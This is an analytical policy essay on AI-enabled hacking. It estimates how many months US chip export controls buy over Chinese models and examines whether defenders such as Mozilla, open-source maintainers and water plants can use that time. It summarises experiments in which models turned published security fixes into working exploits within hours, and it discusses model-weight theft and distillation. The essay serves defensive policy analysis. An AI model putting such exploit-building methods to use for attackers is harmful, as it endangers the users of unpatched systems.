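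Exploit building looks most like a threshold, but in the model's skill rather than in the amount of compute. Running more copies of Opus 4.6 would have been a poor substitute for Mythos Preview in the Firefox test. Training compute probably helps a lab reach that skill, but nobody can say how much is enough because there is no official figure for Mythos Preview's training compute. Huang may be right that China has enough compute, but he has not shown it.

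Once a country has a suitable model, it can attack many weak networks with a modest number of chips. Huang's position is strong here, and would be even if the rough prices above were several times too low. Patel's position is strongest for the search for new flaws, because a state that wants to examine every program its targets use, and re-examine each one when it changes, can always use more chips.

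Limits on training compute and limits on inference compute would help against different attacks. If China does not yet have a model that can build difficult exploits or complete a long attack, limiting its training compute might delay one. Limiting inference compute would force Chinese hackers to search fewer programs for flaws and choose their targets more carefully. Neither limit would do much to protect a badly defended company from the models Chinese hackers already have.

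## How many months a compute lead buys

Limiting China's training compute can delay Chinese labs from reaching a given level of hacking ability, but probably can't prevent them from reaching it. How long the delay lasts depends on how much more compute the United States has and how much Chinese labs can copy. The delay is also shorter when AI as a whole is advancing quickly.

### The size of the lead

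Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a ratio of about seven to one. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts China's share at about 15 percent and the rest of the world's at 10 percent, which leaves the United States with about 75 percent, or five times China's share.

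Epoch AI's figures record where chips end up, so they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group instead compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its transactional scenario, where President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and then falls.

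In the strict scenario, Washington polices remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. The ratio of American to Chinese compute then doubles from six to 12 in 2027. If the American total stayed the same, this would mean those three channels supply about half of the compute Chinese firms can use. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep falling in and out of favour.

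Export controls explain only part of the present gap in compute. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys between a sixth and a seventh as much compute. On these figures, most of the gap comes from the difference in spending, though Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted.

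### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to keep companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. BIS cited national security there but didn't mention hacking.

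Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

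The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. It also covers chips that left the United States earlier if someone later transfers them or changes their use. Operators of data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because BIS considers those countries likely transit points.

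A cluster of 760 H200s is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But it could run a few hundred AI hackers if one Blackwell chip does about as much hacking as one human expert, as the LessWrong commenter's figures imply. Chinese customers could still rent a cluster of that size from each separately operated data centre. The rule is therefore much better suited to delaying Chinese models than to limiting the number of Chinese attackers.

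### From a ratio to a number of months

Better algorithms let a lab train a more capable model on the same chips, so forecasters often multiply computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the result effective compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a lab's effective compute triples even if it buys no hardware.

Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of G each year in both countries, and that China always has 1/R as much as the United States. After t years, China's effective compute is G^t times what it is now. It equals America's present level when G^t = R, which gives

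lag in years = ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a G of 12 as an illustration. A ratio of six then gives a lag of about 8.7 months and a ratio of 12 gives 12 months. Doubling the ratio adds about 3.3 months whatever the starting point, so each additional month costs more compute than the last.

Hardware is the best-measured part of G. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of compute the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If only hardware were improving, a compute ratio of six would put China almost two years behind. Chinese models are much closer than that, so algorithms and copying must shorten the lag a lot.

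Nobody has a reliable current figure for how fast the algorithms are improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, G is 7.5. For G to be 12, they would have to become almost five times as efficient. Another way to estimate G is to work backwards from the lag in hacking, which Epoch AI put at six to seven months in October 2026. With a ratio of six, a lag of 6.5 months implies a G of about 27 (6^(12/6.5) ≈ 27). That is probably too high as an estimate of real progress, because Chinese labs also shorten the lag by copying, and this calculation attributes that effect to faster growth.

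Applied to Rhodium's ratios, these three values give the following lags in months:

| Rhodium's scenario | Ratio | G = 7.5 | G = 12 | G = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, transactional | 7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 2027, strict | 12 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 2030, transactional, slow Chinese chip growth | 5 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 2030, transactional, fast Chinese chip growth | 3 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 2030, strict, slow Chinese chip growth | 17 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
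| 2030, strict, fast Chinese chip growth | 5 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 5.9 |

In 2027, strict enforcement gives the US a lead two or three months longer than the transactional policy does. In 2030, the difference is four to seven months if China's chip industry grows slowly, and two or three if it grows quickly. The comparison assumes that the industry grows at the same rate under both policies, so it doesn't account for Huang's objection that strict controls would make it grow faster.

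A higher G shortens the lag without making the follower any stronger relative to the leader. If AI began to automate its own development and G rose from 12 to 144, a ratio of 12 would give a lag of six months instead of a year, but China would still have a twelfth of America's effective compute.

The formula assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms at any moment. If American labs keep their best methods secret, the real lag is longer. The formula also assumes a constant ratio, but new controls don't remove the chips China already has, so the ratio would change during the lag itself.

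The shakiest assumption is that the ratio between two countries' total compute is also the ratio between their largest training runs. Individual labs train models, and each uses only a fraction of its country's chips. Suppose the largest American run uses 5 percent of American compute, while the Chinese government gives one lab 20 percent of China's. A national ratio of seven then becomes a ratio of 1.75 between the two runs, and the lag at a G of 12 falls to less than three months. The ratio between runs could also be larger than the national ratio if China's compute is scattered among many companies that won't share it.

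### Measured lags in hacking

AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

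AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. But they are closer to a real intrusion, so the larger gap may be more relevant. AISI also warned that its results didn't predict how soon open-weight models would make a jump like the one Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's figure for the gap. Epoch AI and AISI count differently, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap had widened again. AISI counts from one model's release date to another's, while Epoch AI counts back from the present. The leading open-weight model in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scores between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14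 August and held back the weights for two weeks for safety work (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It was therefore about five months behind when it came out. Epoch AI's figure is a month or two higher because no better open-weight model had appeared by October.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect for general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when the company released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. This lag grows by a day every day and drops when a new open-weight model arrives. The lag at release matters most to defenders, because it is the time they had between an ability's first appearance and the day anyone could download it.

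### Open, Chinese and unreleased models

Some measurements cover open-weight models and others cover Chinese ones. In hacking the two groups largely overlap, because GLM and Kimi lead the open-weight models, so AISI and Epoch AI are in effect measuring published Chinese models. But Amazon's Ergo is open-weight and American. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier in general ability, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Limiting China's chips would not delay a model like Ergo, which Chinese hackers can also download.

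Epoch AI finds that Chinese models of any kind have lagged by an average of seven months in general ability since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 for open-weight models from any country. American government testers estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

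All these figures compare publicly known models. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally about six weeks before it announced the model, so an American agency with early access could have had a longer lead than the release dates suggest. Chinese companies can hold back abilities too. Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)), so the company may have a version that hacks better than the one outsiders can test. If Beijing asked for that version, the lag between public models would overstate how far behind China's state hackers are.

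### How the spring forecasts did

In spring 2026, some forecasters expected China to match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos by November. China caught up with Opus 4.6 sooner than that. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June, was already about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)). GLM-5.2 fell short of Opus 4.6 on long attacks, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched it there a month later, averaging 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

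Matching Opus 4.6 was the easier half of the forecast, because that model could rarely build difficult exploits. CAISI also ran ExploitBench, which measures how powerful an exploit models can build from known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did a little better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leaders. The best American models built the strongest type of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 built none. But it completed the whole simulated company attack once in 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. China can therefore look three months behind when measured by first success, and considerably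 further behind when measured by how often a model succeeds.

### Whether GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos

The forecast for Mythos depends largely on GLM-5.3. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 crosses the same threshold of ability "by all measures", and he used it to argue that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos.

He has good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work. In the Firefox experiment he cites, Epoch AI's researchers gave it published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. A Chinese model had done something close to the Firefox work that had separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. However, working from published fixes is easier than finding a new flaw, and the researchers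 couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

The phrase "by all measures" goes too far. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index and Mythos Preview scored 165, though they warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

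At the recent pace of progress, a lab would need only two or three months to close a five-point gap on Epoch AI's index. The best score rose from at least 157 in March to 171 by October, or roughly two points a month. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, the gap would close around November, close to the forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived that month and might have shown whether the forecast was right if Moonshot hadn't reduced its hacking ability. On the public evidence, the forecast was slightly too early for full equality with Mythos Preview but about right for the kind of attack a Chinese model could manage.

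The difference weakens Lambert's argument a little. If GLM-5.3 is somewhat less capable than Mythos Preview, a quiet month after its release is weaker evidence about the effects an open-weight Mythos would have had.

### What shortens the lag whatever the chip count

Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and announced the two models only two months apart. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu attributes all the improvement to further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and to artificial environments for that practice. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, but a lab that can improve this much without training a new base model may depend less on a huge stock of chips than the formula implies.

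Distillation shortens the lag more directly, because training on an American model's answers spares a lab some of the expensive trial and error. The lag then depends largely on how soon the lab can query the American model and how fast it can train on the answers. A larger US compute lead doesn't lengthen the lag by much unless the lab has too few chips even for that training.

The Decoder suggests that the limits of distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind on exploits. Distillation probably helps less here because American companies block many requests for exploits, and a model can't learn much from answers that its developer never received. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview would also have limited distillation.

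Published research and researchers who change employers also shorten the lag. The formula already assumes that good methods reach both countries at once, so only secrecy about methods could add months to the lead. Even then, a follower benefits from knowing that an ability is possible. After April 2026, every Chinese lab knew that a general model could learn to write difficult exploits.

Theft is the most serious threat to a long lead. If Chinese spies copied the weights of an American model, China's lag behind that model would fall to zero, whatever the ratio of compute. China would then need chips only to run the model, and running a thousand AI hackers takes only about a thousand Blackwell chips. A longer lead would make theft more attractive, because the stolen model would be further ahead of anything China had. The November rule formally removed a Biden-era export classification for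 model weights, but that classification limited legal transfers and would not have prevented theft.

Smuggling, by contrast, changes the ratio itself. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers (Rhodium Group). If smuggled chips increased China's compute by half, the lag at a G of 12 would shrink by about two months. A single theft of weights could shorten it far more, which is a reason to put at least as much effort into guarding American labs as into stopping chip smuggling.

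### What could lengthen it

American chip production is growing faster than China's. The Council on Foreign Relations very generously assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia is making more chips and better ones.

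If Huawei were China's only source of chips and 2 percent were the ratio of all compute in use, R would be 50 and the lag at a G of 12 would be almost 19 months. That case is too extreme to be a forecast, because Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States, and Chinese companies still have the American chips they bought or smuggled. But it shows that McGuire's figure of 18 months or more isn't absurd if China lost nearly all access to foreign chips.

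American labs could also lengthen the lag by giving fewer people access to their best models and detecting distillation earlier. Restricting access would reduce their revenue and leave fewer defenders with the models.

### Whether a lead of 18 months is attainable

McGuire thinks his measures could extend the lead to 18 months or more, and Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 has a lead of 12 to 24 months. If chips alone had to produce the lead, the formula with a G of 12 implies that 12 months would require a ratio of 12, 18 months a ratio of 42, and 24 months a ratio of 144. With a G of 7.5, the ratios would be 7.5, 21 and 56.

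The highest ratio in Rhodium's scenarios is 17, which requires both strict enforcement until 2030 and slow growth in China's chip industry. Chip controls alone could therefore produce a 12-month lead, at least if G is not much above 12, but not an 18-month lead.

Starting from the measured lag gives a smaller estimate. Chinese models are now five to seven months behind in hacking, depending on when one counts. If strict enforcement doubled the ratio, it would add between 2.5 months (at a G of 27) and four months (at a G of 7.5), for a total lag of roughly eight to 11 months. To reach 18 months, an end to distillation and other copying would have to add at least seven more. It might, but nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag.

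The historical record also supports the low end of Anthropic's range. The largest gap Epoch AI has found between American and Chinese models since 2023 is 14 months, in general ability. A 12-month lead would be unusual but not unprecedented, while 18 months would be longer than any lead Epoch AI has found. The United States would also have to maintain that longer lead without a single important model being stolen.

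Any extra months of lead would also take time to appear. Chinese labs will train their next models mostly on chips they already have, and data centres abroad can serve them without a licence until February. Even if Washington enforced every rule strictly from December 2026, the lag would probably change little before the second half of 2027.

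## Whether defenders can use the months

Chinese models trail American ones by about five to seven months in hacking, and stricter chip controls might add a few more. That time helps a defender only if someone finds a flaw and a fix reaches the defender's machines before the time runs out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, writes that after Mythos Preview appeared, the White House believed American companies and agencies could fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar tools.

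### From discovery to repair

When a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to check that it is real and report it to the software's developers. The developers then have to write and release a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the later steps.

Defenders first lose time checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that in six months it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. If the finder skips this review, the software's developers have to do it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that anyone can cheaply prompt a model to find a "problem", but a developer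 needs a lot of time to deal with a plausible report that turns out to be wrong.

A finished fix also has to wait for a release. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, covers 18 recent security fixes in Firefox. The median time between a fix appearing in Firefox's public code and its release was 19 days. The researchers consider this fast, and Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates.

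Installation time varies the most. Firefox downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart to install them. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a Windows fix to 90 percent of their computers, and forces a restart on day 11. Hospitals and utilities are much slower because they often can't take systems offline, and IAPS notes that many systems go without a fix for months or years.

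### What early access achieved

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025, and 423 in April 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The April figure is higher than the total for 2025 and includes bugs that had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs Mozilla fixed that spring, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

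The 271 bugs are some of the best evidence that Mythos Preview itself made a difference. In February, Mozilla had used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code, which produced 112 reports and 22 confirmed security bugs. Mythos Preview then found twelve times as many in the same browser, after Opus 4.6 had already found some of the easier ones. But the model may not account for the whole increase. Mozilla says it also got much better at steering the models, running them at scale and filtering their results, and it credits other AI models as well as Mythos Preview. If April's total includes all 271 fixes, the other 152 would still be at least five times a normal month's total.

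Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy, thinks Anthropic's warnings about Mythos are marketing. He ran two cheaper Anthropic models in his own program, and they found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that two of the eight matched bugs found by Mythos Preview. Cheaper models could therefore have found some of the same bugs, but two matches are weak evidence about the rest.

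Money is the other explanation. Glasswing's $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches the size of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Developers given that much free searching would probably have found many more flaws even with an older model. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same budget and code, and nobody has published such a test on a large scale.

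The wider figures have the same problem. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, jumped in the spring, and the rise continued into June. Epoch AI found that the June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure from before the Mythos announcement, but it thinks some of the rise may reflect more interest in looking for bugs.

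Defenders with both the model and the money found far more flaws than usual within weeks, so they can use a lead of a few months at least to search for flaws. For a policy that buys time, it matters less whether the model or the money was mainly responsible. But if it was mainly the money, the United States could get much of the benefit by paying for searches with existing models, however far behind China is.

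### Open-source projects

Open-source developers, many of them volunteers, maintain code used in millions of other products. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the start of Glasswing, and the Linux Foundation was among the partners. But most of the named partners were large technology companies, and IAPS could not tell how much help reached open-source maintainers.

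Anthropic also searched many open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) used the ledger to count how many flaws had reached each step by early September. Anthropic had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, which listed 2,096 as reported to the developers and 202 as fixed. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the number of findings had risen by almost 12,000 to 37,966. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September.

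These numbers make Glasswing look worse than it was. They leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. The ledger also seems to miss some open-source repairs. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and developers usually publish an entry when they have a fix ready. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the findings would still be unfixed.

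In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up. These projects receive the model's reports without human review (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*), which removes Anthropic's bottleneck but gives maintainers more to check. VulnCheck found that the curl project had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl's developers are experienced and used to AI reports, but a volunteer with an evening a week may fall behind quickly.

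### Industrial equipment

For industrial equipment, most of the first head start was gone before the search for flaws properly began. Glasswing's early partners mostly made software for offices, phones and data centres. IAPS noted in the spring that the programme seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial controls, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water treatment plants. In October, six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited 11 firms to bring its models to defenders of such systems. By then, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download since August.

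Operators are also slow to install the fixes they do get. In a 2024 survey by TXOne Networks, which IAPS cites, only 15 percent of industrial organisations said they applied fixes monthly or more often. In most sectors, organisations applied them quarterly or less often. The survey had 150 respondents, so the true figure could easily be 10 or 20 percent, but either way the great majority take longer than a month. TXOne sells security products for industry and so has a commercial interest in the problem, though its finding fits what others report.

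Among the operators, 48 percent gave a shortage of staff or expertise as a reason, and 47 percent worried about stopping operations. A larger US lead over Chinese models would solve neither problem. Some plants also run equipment so old that its maker no longer writes fixes, so a model can find flaws in it that nobody will repair.

### Why a fix can help an attacker

When a developer releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the difference points them to the flaw. They then have until each user installs the fix to build an attack that works against that user.

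This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. IAPS cites data in which the average time from a flaw's publication to its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Attackers have clearly become faster, but these figures probably exaggerate the drop, because attackers have had eight years to exploit the flaws from 2018 and had only days or weeks to exploit the latest ones before the data were collected.

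Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI speeds up the work. From the 18 Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. These worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself, which is easier to attack than the whole browser. The researchers then gave it 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. It built eight exploits that turned an ordinary account into one with full control, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

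Epoch AI's Firefox experiment came closer to a real attack. GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build web pages that could steal visitors' files. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. For each of the six Firefox versions, released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the release date. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

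Users who installed every update on the first day were still vulnerable because Mozilla hadn't yet shipped those fixes. InfoQ describes a related argument by Anil Madhavapeddy in *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Open-source developers often try to keep a flaw quiet until they can release the fix, but AI agents can now identify the flaw from small public clues.

The experiment also has limits that make it less alarming. The price of about $1,000 per version covers only the final attacks. In total, the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment. The flaw revealed by a fix was not enough to attack the most recent versions, because Firefox's other protections held, so GLM-5.3 had to combine it with a second, unpublished one. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so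 later attacks of this kind should be harder. They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome and failed, though they warn that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

Using a lead to make repairs carries a risk, because every repair reveals a flaw to attackers, and a burst of thousands of repairs gives them thousands of hints. Machines that install the fixes quickly end up safer, but those that install them late may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws. A longer lead reduces this risk because it leaves attackers with weaker models, which are worse at using the hints. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, Mythos Preview built eight exploits, while Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, built one.

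### The restriction of June 2026

When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that companies and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy in their contracts. Ferren cites reports that the White House had been alarmed to learn that unauthorised people had got into restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones.

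Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review.

The order lasted 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. It was meant to keep a capability from adversaries, but during those days it took the capability away from the defenders who were supposed to be using the lead. Spies can use the same model that a hospital uses to find flaws, and a government can't check every hospital, small software company and foreign utility that might want access. If it gives access only to those it has checked, they will mostly be large American organisations, which already had the best security teams.

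The order may also leave allies wary of relying on American models after it ends. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that it showed the danger of doing so. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to protect themselves partly by keeping open-weight models in reserve. The best of those are Chinese, so the Stimson Center seems right to warn that such restrictions could push other governments towards Chinese models.

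Ferren proposes giving strong models to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too, and restricting China's access to American chips. That combination makes sense, because chip controls harm defenders less than the other tools for keeping a lead do.

But wide access puts some of the lead at risk. With more users, a Chinese lab has more chances to copy a model through distillation, and there are more accounts to steal. Wide access would probably be worth losing a month of the lead if it gave thousands of defenders a model they otherwise wouldn't have. It would be harder to justify if it led to the theft of the model itself.

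### Whether AI favours defence in the long run

Ferren thinks AI could shift the balance towards defenders, mainly because developers can search their own code for vulnerabilities before they release it. Buchanan made the same argument. Firefox's developers said the era of zero-days will end, according to The Next Web. The result for curl is encouraging, since Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability after years of scrutiny by people and other AI tools.

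The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. Suppose an attacker finds ten flaws in a program, and there is a 95 percent chance, independently for each, that the developers have already repaired it. The chance that at least one still works is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

However, a well-designed program makes the attacker get through several layers. If an attack needs a working flaw in each of two layers, and the odds are the same in both, the chance of having both falls to about 16 percent. If developers also raise their repair rate from 95 to 99 percent, it falls below 1 percent. This example assumes that the flaws are independent. In practice, attackers and defenders with similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Firefox is a fairly good example of such a program. GLM-5.3 had to chain flaws to attack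 it, and Willison reports that the browser's existing protections blocked many of the attempts by Mozilla's own AI tools.

Developers can also remove whole types of flaw. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical parts of programs in languages that prevent the most common memory errors, and adding protections that block entire kinds of exploit. Users would then have fewer fixes to install, and attackers would get fewer hints from those fixes. But six months would be enough for only a small part of this work.

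The claim that owners can search their own code first is true of Mozilla but not of a water plant, which runs code that other companies wrote and usually can't see or change it. The plant has to wait for each supplier to find flaws, fix them and release an update. The Windows test suggests that attackers no longer need the source code. The long-run advantage therefore goes first to companies that write their own software and can update it quickly. New flaws also keep appearing, and Woodward and Rogoyski worry about programs that people with little training now write with AI and put into everyday use.

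The evidence from real attacks is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March that AI attackers were noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the campaigns they reviewed, AI exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords, and didn't break into networks with sound basic security. That favours defenders who take basic precautions, but many don't take them.

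### Six more months for a browser and a water plant

Six months would give Firefox's developers about 26 more weekly releases. They could search more of the code with the best model, though each search should find less if the easier flaws are already fixed. The extra lead would also leave Chinese attackers with a weaker model for turning each week's fixes into attacks.

But a browser maker has an easier way to get that second benefit. GLM-5.3 needed at least 12 hours to build an attack from a published fix. If Mozilla kept fixes private until it could ship them, or got them to users within a few hours of publishing them, those attacks would mostly come too late. This would also work against criminals using American models and spies using stolen ones, whom a lead over China doesn't stop. Another six months would help a browser maker, but faster releases would probably help more.

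A water plant could gain more from the time, because its repairs take longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the maker of a controller needs three months to write and test a fix after learning of a flaw, and that the plant installs fixes once a year. The fix then reaches the plant three to 15 months after the flaw is discovered, depending on when the yearly installation falls. The plant's chance of installing it before the lead ends is about one in four with a six-month lead and three in four with a 12-month lead.

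Those odds assume that defenders start promptly. If they begin searching industrial software six months late, as happened in 2026, the fix arrives after nine to 21 months. A six-month lead then doesn't help the plant, and a 12-month lead gives it a one-in-four chance, the same as a six-month lead with a prompt start. The real odds are somewhat worse, because attackers can study the fix as soon as the maker releases it, and working out the flaw from a fix takes less skill than finding it unaided. If the maker has stopped supporting the controller, no lead is long enough, because no fix will come.

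The plant could protect itself in other ways in the meantime. It could take its controls off the public internet, replace default passwords and make sure staff can run the pumps by hand. None of this requires a frontier model or a fix from the supplier, and much of it would take only weeks. A plant that still hasn't done it probably lacks staff and money more than time.

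## What AI hacking gains an attacker in crime, espionage and war

Suppose a hacker gets into the water plant before the fix arrives. A criminal would demand money, a spy might only want to stay unnoticed, and a government at war would want to stop the pumps when it suited its army. Some scholars of cyber conflict have argued for more than a decade that hacking works for theft and spying but works poorly as a way to win wars or extract concessions. They made their main arguments before AI could hack well, so it matters how much each argument depends on skilled hackers being scarce.

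### Why some scholars doubt that hacking wins wars

Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) starts from the Prussian general Clausewitz's idea that an act of war is at least potentially violent, is a means to an end, and has a political purpose. Rid argued that no cyberattack on record met all three conditions. Politically motivated hacking had amounted to sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are much older than computers. Code can hurt people only by making a machine do the harm, and most machines on a network can't hurt anyone.

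AI could make violent sabotage by hacking more common, since it has been rare partly because few people know how to take over a machine such as a turbine. But governments that do have such people have mostly held back in peacetime, presumably for fear of retaliation, and AI doesn't remove that fear.

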